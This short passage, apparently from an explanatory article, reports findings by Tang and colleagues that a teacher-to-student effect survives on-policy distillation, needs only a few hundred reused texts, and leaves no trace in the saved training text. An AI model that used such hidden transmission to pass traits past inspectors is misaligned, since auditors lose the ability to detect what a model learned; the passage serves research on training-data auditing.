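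Tang and colleagues also found the effect in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies only probabilities for each next word. A few hundred short texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the effect that 20,000 texts did. An inspector who searched the saved text would find only the student's writing, so they would need a training log that identifies the teacher.
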